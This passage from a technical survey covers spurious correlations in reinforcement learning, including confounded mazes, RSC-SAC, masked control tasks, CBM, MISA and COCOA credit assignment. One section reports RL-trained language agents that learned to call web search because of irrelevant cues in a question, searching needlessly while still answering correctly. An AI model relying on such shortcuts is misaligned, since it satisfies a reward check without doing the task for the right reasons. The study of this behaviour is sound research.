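| No colours | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| No door position | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.230 | 0.607 |

The agent that saw everything represented each combination of colour and position as a separate maze, so it treated a grey door in a familiar place as new. Retraining the decision part recovered 71% of the loss on average, because the encoder still represented the door's position. When the real door was hidden, the encoder learned to distinguish only colours, and retraining the decision part recovered 27%. The division between the two kinds of regret is rough because the values varied a lot between runs.

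The false doors forced the third agent to depend on colour, so its failure is little evidence of whether agents discard the door's position without being forced to. A second experiment is more informative. Hüyük and colleagues took the agent that saw everything and reduced its representation from 64 channels, hoping it would discard the irrelevant colours. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose because the smaller encoder kept the colour and lost information that the task required, and total regret did not improve. As in the two-feature example, pressure to keep less information favours the true cause only if that cause also takes the least capacity to represent.

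The same two patterns appeared in a deterministic version of Pong that ends after one point. A progress bar showed how many frames had passed, like the step count in the maze Watch the Time. An agent that saw only this bar learned to play almost perfectly, with a regret of 0.023. When the game started after a random delay that the bar didn't count, its regret rose to 0.954, most of it recognition regret. An agent that saw the whole screen also failed after the delay, with a regret of 0.655, but 0.652 of this was decision regret. Its representation included the ball and paddles, but it had learned to use the bar.

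### Factors tied together by a hidden cause

Hiding the colours works because colour is irrelevant to the maze. When both correlated factors matter, an agent can't safely ignore either. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both follow the daily rhythm of sun and human activity, which the car doesn't observe, but brightness doesn't cause traffic. If a special event fills the roads one night, the car faces heavy traffic in the dark, which it has never had to deal with.

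Ding and colleagues describe such tasks as *state-confounded Markov decision processes*. At each step, a hidden variable c is drawn from a distribution P_c. Each factor of the next state then depends on the current state s, the action a and c:

next value of factor i ~ Pᵢ( · | s, a, c)

The reward depends only on the state and action. Because several factors share c, they can be correlated even if none affects another.

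The agent's aim is to do as well as possible under the worst distribution of the hidden variable that is within a distance σ of the one in training:

maximise over π the minimum of V(π, P) over all P with distance(P, P_c) ≤ σ

Here V(π, P) is the expected return of policy π when c follows the distribution P.

Ordinary robust reinforcement learning also trains the agent for the worst case, but it lets the transition probabilities change a little for each state and action separately. In practice, this often means adding small random noise to the state. Such noise might move a car slightly or make the evening slightly brighter, but it won't fill an empty road with cars at night. Noise large enough to do that would also produce many impossible states and make the agent too cautious to be useful.

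A game from their proof makes the difference concrete. The state has two yes-or-no factors, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step where they are equal. They start equal. The agent's first action then sets one factor, the hidden variable sets the other, and both stay fixed for the rest of the game. In training the hidden variable is always 0. In a game of 101 steps, two policies compare as follows:

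- Always choosing 0 earns 101 in training. If the hidden variable becomes 1 three quarters of the time, it earns 1 + 100 × 1/4 = 26.
- Choosing at random earns 1 + 100 × 1/2 = 51 on average in either case.

An agent that prepares for ordinary noise still always chooses 0, because the noise makes neither action more attractive. An agent that prepares for a change in the hidden variable chooses at random. It does better in the worst case but gives up about half of its reward in training, which is a large loss if the variable never changes.

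Ding and colleagues claim an advantage of at least T/8 in a game of T steps whenever σ is above 1/2. But the advantage in this game is (T − 1)(σ − 1/2), which is close to zero when σ is just above 1/2, so the example supports the claim only for larger values of σ. It proves that ordinary robustness can fail badly, but one constructed game can't establish how often that happens.

### Changing one factor and predicting what follows

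A real agent doesn't know the hidden variable or its distribution. Ding and colleagues therefore approximate the effect of changing it with an algorithm called RSC-SAC, which builds on the off-policy method SAC:

1. Store the agent's experience in a replay buffer as usual.
2. Take a batch of stored states and select some of them for alteration. In each of these, pick one factor at random.
3. Replace its value with the value from another state in the batch. The rule prefers a state that differs greatly in this factor and little in the others. It maximises the squared difference in the chosen factor divided by the sum of squared differences in the rest.
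4. Use a learned model to predict the reward and next state that the original action would produce from the altered state.
5. Train the agent on a mixture of real and altered experience.

In the Lift task, a robot arm must lift a cube that is green when it is on the left of the table and red when it is on the right. Step 3 can put a red cube on the left. Step 4 is necessary because the stored reward and next state belong to the original scene. The model learns a table of which inputs affect which outputs, and a penalty favours using few links. If the model has dropped the link from colour to reward, it predicts the same reward for the red cube as for a green one in the same place.

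The model learns from the same data as the agent, so its data contain the same ambiguity. The penalty probably resolves this correctly in Lift because the cube's exact position is more informative than its colour, which only indicates which half of the table the cube is on. Once the position is known, the colour is redundant. If the misleading factor were as informative as the real one, the penalty would provide no good basis for selecting the real one.

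Ding and colleagues tested the algorithm on four driving tasks and four robot arm tasks. A score of 1 equals SAC's performance under training conditions. The table gives the scores after the correlation changes, and its fourth column covers a version of SAC trained with Gaussian noise added to the states.

| Task | Pattern in training | SAC | SAC with noise | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
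| CarType | trucks slow, motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Lift | green cube left, red cube right | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | direction of dirt indicates side of cube | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | other driver always aggressive | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Stack | cube and plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
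| Door | handle low when door is near | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC did best in all eight tasks, including when compared with five other methods. Its scores under training conditions stayed between 0.92 and 1.06, so it lost much less performance there than the two-factor game suggests. RSC-SAC trains on a mixture of ordinary and altered experience instead of searching for the worst case. This is less pessimistic than the formal objective, which may be one reason the loss was small.

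Training with noise, by contrast, made SAC worse in six of the eight tasks. Swapping factors, in turn, did not protect against heavy noise in Lift. With small random noise added at test time, RSC-SAC scored 0.94 and SAC 0.77, but with ten times as much noise they scored 0.44 and 0.46.

The first four tasks in the table have what Ding and colleagues call a *distraction* correlation, between a relevant factor and an irrelevant one. The last four have a *composition* correlation, between two relevant factors. Penalising large weights in SAC's first layer, which encourages it to ignore inputs, helped on the distraction tasks but not on the composition tasks. One would expect this, since an agent can't stack a cube on a plate if it ignores the plate.

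Predicting the consequences of a swap was as important as the swap itself. In Behavior, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.41 when the algorithm kept the old reward and next state, and to 0.51 when the model had no table of links. The share of altered experience mattered less. Shares from 20% to 70% worked well, but 1% gave no robustness and more than 80% harmed performance even under training conditions.

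RSC-SAC has a clear advantage over CausalPPO because it doesn't need anyone to name the misleading factor. But it needs the state as a list of separate factors, and the largest state tested had 110 numbers. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that some swaps break real causal links. For example, if wet roads always accompany rain, the algorithm may still train the agent on situations with heavy rain and a dry road.

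### Language agents that search when they see a cue

A large language model can act as an agent by calling tools, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning and reward them only for a correct final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training teaches agents to call a tool because of a superficial feature of the question.

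The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from Python. In each training run, they added one of three cues to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems: a line that named a web index as the source, the word "reference" as a tag, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues in itself indicates whether a question needs a search.

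After training, they gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. Since the problem is otherwise the same, any difference in how often the agent searches is due to the cue. This is an intervention on the cue in the sense of do(X = x), and few of the Atari experiments included one. The table shows the results for DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, an easier set of school problems that the agent hadn't trained on.

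| Cue | DeepMath: searches with / without cue | GSM8K: searches with / without cue | GSM8K: correct with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |

Before training, the model almost never searched on these problems, with or without a cue. The web index cue had the largest effect, raising the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points but lowering accuracy by only 1.4 points. An agent can search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a test that checks only answers could easily miss the habit.

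In the reverse experiment, by contrast, the agent didn't learn to call Python on factual questions with programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, even though Yang and colleagues had added those cues to the mathematics problems. They attribute this to *task competence*. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. On this account, a cue can become attached to a tool only once the agent has learned to use the tool well. This is consistent with credit assignment, since a reward can't be attributed to a cue if using the tool didn't produce that reward.

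The cue's meaning might also explain the result, so they swapped the cues. Programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on mathematics problems had no clear effect on the use of Python. A strong habit therefore appeared only when the agent had learned the task and the cue suited the tool. But the comparison includes only one task that the agent learned and one that it didn't, and the two differ in many other ways. Training the agent longer on mathematics, until it improved, would better test the competence explanation.

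An imperfect correlation was enough to produce the effect. For the answer-tag cue, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cued questions that were factual. At 80%, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% the effect was gone. They ran each condition only once, for 30 training steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Still, counterexamples seem to have helped much less here than in CoinRun, where 2% of the levels made a large difference. This is probably because a CoinRun agent loses its reward when it runs past the coin, whereas a needless search doesn't reduce the language agent's reward if its answer is right.

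Yang and colleagues therefore make needless tool calls costly:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct (otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

For each call, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, receives the question, the tool and the agent's input, and judges whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. With this *tool-necessity reward*, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without a cue, and it was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, an agent trained without cues.

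It is less clear that the agent learned when a search is necessary. The cue never appeared on a mathematics problem in training, so the judge could not penalise the mistake that the test measures. Most of the penalties probably fell on searches for factual questions that the judge rated as answerable from memory by a competent model. The penalty may have taught the agent to search less in general, and an agent that never searches gets a perfect result on mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues report the effect of the penalty only on mathematics. To settle the question, they would need to measure how often the penalised agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

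## Control tasks padded with irrelevant variables

The misleading cues in CartPole and CoinRun strongly predicted success, but real sensors more often produce many readings that predict very little, such as the room temperature for a robot learning to walk. An agent may learn more slowly because it has to find out which of these inputs to ignore, and it may fail later if it still relies on some of them when they change. Researchers tend to describe both problems as a lack of robustness to distractors, but an experiment can demonstrate one without the other.

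### Twelve tasks with 40 extra variables

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, padded 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. In these tasks a two-legged walker has to run, for example, or a fish has to swim. The agent normally receives a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. Senapati and Hanna added 40 numbers that affect neither the reward nor the robot's movement:

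- 20 random variables, which take a new value at every step from a fixed range around a fixed centre
- 20 action-driven variables, computed as Wa + b, where a is the agent's action and W and b contain random numbers that stay the same throughout training

The random variables correlate with reward only by chance, and more data makes such correlations disappear. The action-driven variables are more tempting because their correlation with reward is real:

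- action → movement → reward
- action → 20 extra variables → nothing

The action is a common cause, like the kettle's switch. These robots have at most six motors, so 20 different mixtures of the motor commands determine the action exactly. Once a walker has a regular gait, its last action also indicates roughly where it is in its stride, so the extra variables can stand in for joint angles. That part of the correlation is policy confounding, since a robot that moves at random has no gait. Senapati and Hanna always added both kinds of variable, so their results don't show which kind did more damage.

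### A mask with one weight per variable

The algorithms they tested, SAC, TD3 and PPO, each train an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. Senapati and Hanna multiplied every input variable by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate:

masked xᵢ = σ(φᵢ) × xᵢ, with σ(φ) = 1 / (1 + e^−φ)

Each φᵢ starts at 0, so every gate starts half open. The gates are the same in every state, and both networks receive the masked variables. The agent receives no information about which variables are irrelevant. Training adjusts the gates only to reduce the ordinary loss of either the actor or the critic, as chosen by the experimenter.

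For comparison, an *oracle* agent received only the relevant variables. Averaged over the 12 tasks and ten random seeds, agents that received the extra variables without a mask did consistently worse than the oracle with all three algorithms. Agents with the mask came much closer to the oracle's performance.

The gates separated variables most clearly where the agent performed well. In a task where a two-jointed arm reaches for a small target, all but two of SAC's gates ended up near 0 or 1. For a six-link swimmer, which SAC controlled less well, most gates stayed in between, although relevant variables still tended to rank above irrelevant ones. It isn't clear whether clearer separation improves performance or results from it, because an agent that has learned a task also gets better information about which variables matter.

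*MaDi* (2023), an earlier method by Grooten and colleagues, learns a mask that changes with each observation. The paper defines a distraction as any input that could change without altering the best policy or its value. In images, a pixel can be a distraction in one frame and important in the next. In the padded tasks, the same variables are irrelevant throughout. The fixed mask did better than *MaDi* with SAC and about as well with TD3.

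The mask trained well with either the actor loss or the critic loss alone, but training a single mask with both produced useless gates and returns near zero. Senapati and Hanna attribute this to conflicting gradients, because actors and critics tend to need different representations. In support of this, SAC worked well when the actor and the critic each had their own mask.

There may be another cause. SAC trains its actor to raise the critic's estimate of its actions. If the actor's loss can also change the critic's input, it can raise the estimate by making the state appear more valuable, without improving the action. The version trained on the actor's loss prevents this, but a shared mask trained on both losses might allow it again.

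### Why noise slows learning even with unlimited data

Senapati and Hanna show that irrelevant variables can do harm even when the agent has enough data to rule them out. They use a regression problem similar to the one a critic has to solve. The target is Y = mX + c, where X has mean 0 and variance 1. An irrelevant variable D is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model predicts w₀ + w₁X + w₂D, and the correct value of w₂ is 0.

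With unlimited data at every step, gradient descent changes the weights by exactly

- w₀: −α(w₀ + w₂/2 − c)
- w₁: −α(w₁ − m)
- w₂: −α(w₀/2 + w₂/3 − c/2)

where α is the step size. D has no effect on w₁. But its average is 1/2, so it can supply part of the constant c, and this makes w₀ and w₂ interfere with each other.

According to the equations, if all weights start at zero and α is 0.01, w₂ rises to about a third of c over the first 250 steps, so the model attributes a good part of the constant to noise. The error then shrinks, but it takes about 1,050 steps to halve, while without D the error in w₀ would halve every 69 steps. A single irrelevant variable therefore makes the last part of learning about 15 times slower.

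This example depends on how the variable is scaled. If routine standardization gave D mean 0 and variance 1, the weights would no longer interfere and would all converge at the same rate. The random variables in the control tasks are also not centred on zero, so the same mechanism could slow learning there. Repeating the tasks with standardized inputs would show how much of the slowdown it explains.

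The regression also shows what the mask does. For small steps, Senapati and Hanna's update equations imply that

change in φᵢ = wᵢ (1 − σ(φᵢ)) × change in wᵢ

The gate therefore opens while the weight grows in size and closes while it shrinks. When w₂ starts to decline, the closing gate makes D's influence fall faster than it would from the drop in weight alone. In simulations with 50 random starting points, the masked model converged faster and more steadily than the unmasked one.

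The same equation suggests that the mask doesn't protect against a cue that fits the training data perfectly. In the two-feature example at the start, where x₂ = 3x₁ throughout training, the weight on the irrelevant x₂ only grows, so its gate opens. If the weights start at zero and the gates start half open, training with small steps gives effective weights of about (0.096, 0.301), slightly worse than the (0.1, 0.3) that the agent learns without a mask. The mask speeds up the removal of irrelevant variables only when the training data contain evidence that they are useless.

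Random noise alone may not be very harmful. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared SAC and six other methods on 20 tasks from the same suite, testing the agents with the same kind of noise as in training. Performance fell only moderately when they increased the number of noise variables from 2 to 128, or the standard deviation of the noise from 0.2 to 8. They added no action-driven variables, which might explain why the extra variables seem to have done more damage in Senapati and Hanna's tasks.

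Luo and colleagues also found that another small change to the network, *layer normalization*, can greatly improve performance. It rescales the values inside a network to a standard range. On a hard task in which a finger turns an object, it raised SAC's score from 178 to 496 out of 1,000. It raised the score of DeepMDP, which also learns to predict rewards and its own next representation, from 168 to 926. Senapati and Hanna compared their mask with plain networks, so it is not yet known how much the mask would improve a normalized one.

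When Luo and colleagues mixed the noise with the real variables so that every input contained some of both, all the methods did much worse as the noise grew. A mask with one weight per input would help little here, because setting any weight to zero would also remove part of the real state.

### How CBM tests each variable

A method can test directly which variables matter instead of relying on the agent's loss to shrink the weights on irrelevant ones. The theoretical standard for this is *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dishwashing robot, for which two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper are bisimilar.

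An agent can treat bisimilar states as one without losing anything it needs to act well. But Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that a representation that keeps every detail also meets the definition of bisimulation, so a method needs something else to make the representation discard distractors. Their method limits how much information the representation can hold.

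Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of variables that will do. Their method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the reward from the action and all the variables, and also with any one variable hidden.
2. For each variable j, measure how much worse the prediction gets without it. The measure is the conditional mutual information, E[log p(r | everything) − log p(r | everything except j)]. If it exceeds a threshold, conclude that the reward depends on j.
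3. Test every pair of variables in the same way, to find out whether one helps to predict the next value of the other.
4. Keep the variables that the reward depends on, along with all those that influence them directly or through other variables.
5. Set the remaining variables to zero before they reach the policy.

Step 4 is needed because an agent has to predict later rewards too. In CartPole, the pole's angle and the cart's position are enough to predict the next reward, but their velocities determine the later angle and position.

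CBM can reject action-driven variables because they add no information once the predictor has the real state and the current action. An earlier method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), keeps all of these variables because it keeps every variable that the agent can influence. CDL can also discard variables that the agent needs but can't influence, such as a traffic light.

Wang and colleagues tested CBM on three robot arm tasks and two walking and running tasks, with the 20 random and 20 action-driven variables that Senapati and Hanna later adopted. Step 3 is difficult for a robot arm because objects stay still until the arm touches them, and ordinary models predict such abrupt changes poorly. CBM instead scores many possible next values and picks the best. On a task where the arm picks up a block, this classified 95.7% of the variables correctly, compared with 53.2% for direct prediction.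 (Both figures assume that the method already knows which variables the reward depends on.)

CBM learned almost as fast as the oracle in three of the five tasks. The benefit was largest in hard tasks, such as one where the arm has to use an L-shaped tool to pull a block within reach and then put it in a box. After 40,000 episodes in that task, an agent that received every variable had learned only to grasp the tool.

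These results did not carry over to the wider set of tasks. Senapati and Hanna found that CBM did about as well as their mask on the cheetah and walker environments that Wang and colleagues had used, but far worse on average over all 12 tasks. Mistakes may harm CBM more because the policy cannot use a variable that CBM wrongly sets to zero, just as the agents in the T-Maze could not use the signal, whereas a sigmoid gate never reaches exactly zero. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with another method, Denoised MDP, which removed important joint angles and speeds from the walker task and failed, although almost every other method learned the task quickly.

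### What happens when the extra variables change

Most of this evidence is about learning speed. Senapati and Hanna's results for SAC and TD3 are harder to classify because they tested these agents in environments with newly drawn values of W and b and new centres for the random variables. An unmasked agent could therefore have scored badly because it learned slowly, relied on the old mixtures, or both. PPO's scores come from the training episodes, so its shortfall is clear evidence of slower learning. Scoring SAC and TD3 on the original variables as well would separate the two effects.

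Wang and colleagues separately tested trained policies for picking up or stacking blocks by replacing all the irrelevant variables with random noise. Only CBM and the oracle kept roughly the same success rates. CDL's policies got worse because they still received irrelevant variables, which now had unfamiliar values.

As with CausalPPO in CartPole, CBM's stability follows from its design, but CBM worked out from data which variables to hide.

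CBM's tests can fail, though, when two variables carry the same information. In the two-feature example, hiding either x₁ or x₂ doesn't worsen the prediction because the other variable supplies the same information. Both score zero, so CBM would discard them, including the one that produces the reward. If the correlation were slightly imperfect, the result would depend on the threshold and on errors in the learned predictors. The padded tasks don't test this case, since no single extra variable is likely to match a joint angle that closely.

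### Looking for relations that hold in several environments

More variation in training can resolve this ambiguity. Suppose the agent in the two-feature example also trains in an environment where x₂ = 2x₁. The weights now have to satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the only solution is the correct weights, (1, 0).

Zhang and colleagues build on this idea in a method called MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction), which Clare Lyle also presents in her thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022). The simpler, linear version works like this:

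1. Collect experience in several training environments and label each piece with the environment it came from.
2. Find the variables whose relation to the reward is the same in every environment, using a statistical test called invariant causal prediction.
3. For each variable found, look for variables that predict its next value equally well in every environment, and add them to the set.
4. Repeat until there is nothing more to add.

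Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with three variables:

- next x₁ = x₁ + noise
- next x₂ = x₂ + noise
- next x₃ = x₂ + noise

The variable x₃ is a delayed, noisy copy of x₂, and nothing depends on it. The three training environments differed in the noise on each variable. MISA kept x₁ and x₂ and dropped x₃. A linear predictor trained on the two kept variables made no errors in test environments where x₃ was set to new values. The errors of a second linear predictor, trained on all three variables, grew with the value of x₃ because its weight on x₃ was small but not zero. For example, a weight of 0.01 produces an error of 10 when x₃ is 1,000.

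The linear version would be impractical in the padded control tasks because its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The 40 irrelevant variables alone form about 1.1 trillion possible subsets. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built a neural network version, in which a classifier is trained to identify a state's environment from its representation and the encoder is trained to prevent this.

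They tested this approach with SAC on a version of CartPole in which the agent first has to swing the pole upright. The agent received extra inputs that were copies of the state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by 3 at test time. They added a little noise to the real variables, so the copies were more precise. They also told the agent which environment it was in, so it could in principle correct for the multiplier during training.

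MISA had a much smaller gap between its training and test scores than SAC trained on both environments together. This comparison is direct evidence about failure at test time, unlike most of the results from the padded tasks. But a small gap doesn't guarantee a high test score, since an agent that does equally badly in training and testing also has a small gap.

According to Lyle's thesis, two or three training environments can be enough to identify the right variables, whereas earlier researchers found that ordinary training needed thousands. But the environments must differ in the misleading variable. If the opponent follows the ball in every game of Pong, or the coin is at the end of every CoinRun level, the misleading relation is as stable as the real one, so MISA cannot rule it out.

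The theory also assumes that the next values of the variables are independent once the current state and action are known. In the thesis's example, two variables break this assumption because they follow the same coin flip. Brightness and traffic in Ding and colleagues' driving task also break it because they share a hidden cause. CBM makes a similar assumption, but Wang and colleagues found that CBM still worked in robot tasks where some variables violated the assumption.

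### A bound on the error from irrelevant inputs

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) relates the size of an agent's errors to the share of irrelevant inputs it uses. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded data. Here it uses the data to build a world model, which predicts the next state. If all the data come from driving in the rain, for example, the model may learn that switching on the wipers slows the car down.

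The starting point is the ambiguity in the two-feature example. If an irrelevant variable always equals g times a real one in the data, the model can put a weight of λ on the irrelevant variable, subtract gλ from the weight on the real one, and fit the data equally well. In that example, g is 3 and the agent ended up with λ = 0.3.

They then bound the difference between the value of a policy in the learned model and its value in reality:

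error ≤ [2√2 R / (1 − γ)²] √ε + [γRS / 2(1 − γ)²] × [ne + (1 + g)λ n(n + k)ρ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- ρ is the share of spurious inputs. A model that predicts 10 variables from 10 variables and 2 action values has 120 possible links. If it uses 30 spurious ones, ρ is 0.25.
- n and k are the numbers of state variables and action values.
- R and S are the largest possible reward and the largest possible value of a state variable.
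- e is the largest error that remains even with the correct weights.
- g and λ are the largest such values for any irrelevant variable.
- ε measures how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data, using the KL divergence.

With everything else fixed, doubling the share of spurious inputs doubles the last term. If the share is zero, the term is zero, however strongly the irrelevant variables correlate with the real ones.

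The proof assumes that the true relations are linear, that rewards and state variables have fixed limits, and that the policy stays close to the one that collected the data. The irrelevant variables must also be unrelated to the real ones outside the training data. The model must include every variable that matters, so the bound does not cover the harm done by dropping one.

The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and R, no policy can be worth more than 100R, so the error can't exceed 100R. But the first term of the bound alone exceeds 100R once ε is above about 0.0000125. The bound is therefore larger than the largest possible error for any policy that differs noticeably from the one that generated the data. It gives a reason to expect that having fewer spurious inputs helps, but it can't be used to predict how much value an agent would lose by keeping them.

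## Crediting actions through irrelevant details of the rewarding state

Agents in the padded control tasks had to learn which inputs to ignore when choosing an action. Irrelevant variables can also mislead the learning algorithm afterwards, when it works out which actions led to a reward. If the rewarding state still shows what the agent did earlier, the algorithm may treat that action as essential, even if another would have brought the same reward. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) identified this fault in *hindsight credit assignment* in their paper *Would I have gotten that reward?*, and proposed Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA) to fix it.

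### How hindsight credit assignment works

REINFORCE credits each action with all the reward that follows it, related or not. Discounting reduces this noise, but it also shrinks the credit for early actions that matter. With γ = 0.95, an action 100 steps before a reward is credited with only 0.6% of it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed using relevance instead of time in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019). Their algorithm looks back from an outcome and estimates how relevant an earlier choice was to it. Suppose the agent was in state s and later reached state s′. In the notation of Meulemans and colleagues, the contribution of action a is

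w(s, a, s′) = p(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) − 1

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s, and p(a | s, s′) is the probability that the agent picked a, given that it later reached s′. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals how often the agent reaches s′ after a, divided by how often it reaches s′ from s on average. A coefficient of 0 therefore means that a makes no difference, 1 means that the agent reaches s′ twice as often after a, and −1 means that it never reaches s′ after a.

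For a later reward R, the algorithm changes the policy in the direction

R × Σ w(s, a, s′) ∇π(a | s)

with the sum over all the actions available in s. It can thus learn about actions that the agent didn't take. For a reward that arrives with the action itself, the version that Meulemans and colleagues tested uses the ordinary REINFORCE update.

*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) explains that a network can learn p(a | s, s′) by supervised learning, since it only has to predict the agent's action from the earlier and later states. Estimating the ratio well is harder, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) attempts to make the estimates stable enough for deep reinforcement learning.

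Alipov and colleagues also say that the method does not adjust actions that have no effect. But an action can affect the later state without affecting the reward.

### Two cups and one reward

Suppose the tea robot takes a red cup, a blue cup or no cup, each with probability 1/3, and then pours hot water. It gets a reward of 1 with either cup and 0 without one. The cup's colour does not affect the reward, but the robot's camera registers it, so it is part of the state in which the robot is rewarded.

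In one episode, the robot takes the red cup and gets the reward. The table shows the coefficients when the algorithm looks back from the full state and when it looks back from the reward alone.

| Action | p(a), given the full state | Coefficient | p(a), given only the reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Blue cup | 0 | −1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| No cup | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

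After an episode with the red cup, looking back from the full state, which includes the cup's colour, makes the red cup seem indispensable and the blue cup seem as bad as no cup. After an episode with the blue cup, the blue cup seems indispensable and the red cup seems as bad as no cup. If the state leaves out the colour, both cups always get the same credit.

To see what this does to learning, let the policy have one adjustable score per action, which it turns into probabilities in the usual way (a softmax). Each score then changes by π(a) × w × R, times the step size. In the order red, blue, none, the changes after a rewarded episode with the red cup are

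- full state: +2/3, −1/3, −1/3
- reward alone: +1/6, +1/6, −1/3

REINFORCE would also make the changes +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, so looking back from the full state has achieved nothing.

Averaged over the robot's three choices, both methods change the scores by +1/9, +1/9 and −2/9, which is the true gradient. The irrelevant colour therefore adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it, whereas the irrelevant feature x₂ biased the weights in the two-feature example. The variance, summed over the three scores, is 0.37 with the full state and 0.037 with the reward alone, so the robot needs ten times as many episodes with the full state to estimate the gradient equally well.

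Noise can still lead to a lasting habit. Updates without a baseline commit the robot to actions that are rewarded early, so a few early successes with the red cup may leave it always taking that cup. This does not reduce the robot's reward until the red cup is unavailable, for example because it is in the dishwasher.

REINFORCE also works fairly well here if it uses the advantage, a standard remedy that subtracts the average return of 2/3 and lowers the variance to 0.074. COCOA's lead in this kitchen example is therefore modest, and a convincing case for it requires a task where subtracting an average isn't enough.

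Meulemans and colleagues prove that the collapse occurs whenever every sequence of actions leads deterministically to a different state. The later state then reveals every earlier action, so the actions the agent took have a hindsight probability of 1, all alternatives have 0, and the estimate equals REINFORCE. Real environments can come close to this, because almost every action leaves some trace in a camera image or a list of exact joint positions. This detail helps an agent choose well but makes it harder to assign credit.

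### Measuring contributions to the reward

COCOA replaces the later state s′ in the coefficient with an encoding u of the rewarding outcome. Meulemans and colleagues test two encodings. *COCOA-reward* uses the value of the reward. *COCOA-feature* trains a network to predict the reward and uses the activity of its last hidden layer, which should represent the object that produced the reward.

They prove that the gradient estimate is unbiased under two conditions:

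- The encoding is *fully predictive* of the reward. This means that p(reward | s, a, u) = p(reward | u) after any delay, so anyone who knows u learns nothing more about the reward from the earlier state and action.
- The coefficients are exact.

The first condition prevents the encoding from leaving out too much. Suppose the robot presses the kettle's switch half the time and then always pours into a cup. If u records only that it poured, the hindsight probability of pressing the switch is 1/2, the same as under the policy, so the coefficient for pressing it is 0. The algorithm then learns nothing about the switch, although the reward depends on it, which is a false omission in the encoding of the outcome. The condition allows irrelevant details such as the colour of the cup, which is why the full state also gives an unbiased estimate.

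The second condition rarely holds, because a network has to learn the coefficients and its errors can bias the gradient. The correct coefficients also change whenever the policy does. Meulemans and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the network the policy's current outputs as an extra input.

Their theorem on variance ranks the estimators:

reward alone ≤ encoding u ≤ more detailed encoding ≤ full state ≤ REINFORCE

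The proof relies on averaging. In the kitchen, the full-state update is (+2/3, −1/3, −1/3) for the red cup and (−1/3, +2/3, −1/3) for the blue cup. Their average is (+1/6, +1/6, −1/3), which is the update from the reward alone. Dropping a detail replaces several updates with their average, which can lower the variance but never raise it.

The theorem covers only tasks in which the reward comes at the final step and the agent adjusts only its first choice. Meulemans and colleagues tested the ranking beyond these tasks in randomly generated trees, where every combination of state and action has its own reward. They varied how many successors neighbouring states share. With no shared successors, looking back from the full state was as noisy as REINFORCE, and it became less noisy as more paths led to the same states. When they added detail to COCOA's encoding, its variance rose towards that of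 the full-state method. They used exact coefficients throughout, so these results don't depend on how well a network learns.

### A key, many apples and a treasure

The main experiment uses a one-dimensional track. The agent can pick up a key at the first step. It then collects apples with random values and reaches a door. If it has the key, it gets the treasure behind the door.

The apples don't depend on the key, but the state records whether the agent has it, so the full-state method credits picking up the key for every apple the agent collects while carrying it. If the agent picks up the key half of the time, the coefficient for that action is 1 for each of these apples, when it should be 0. Averaging can't remove this noise, because the values of the apples vary between episodes. An apple's value carries no information about whether the agent picked up the key, so COCOA-reward gives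 that action no credit for the apples.

Meulemans and colleagues compared the methods with 100 steps between key and door, over 30 random seeds:

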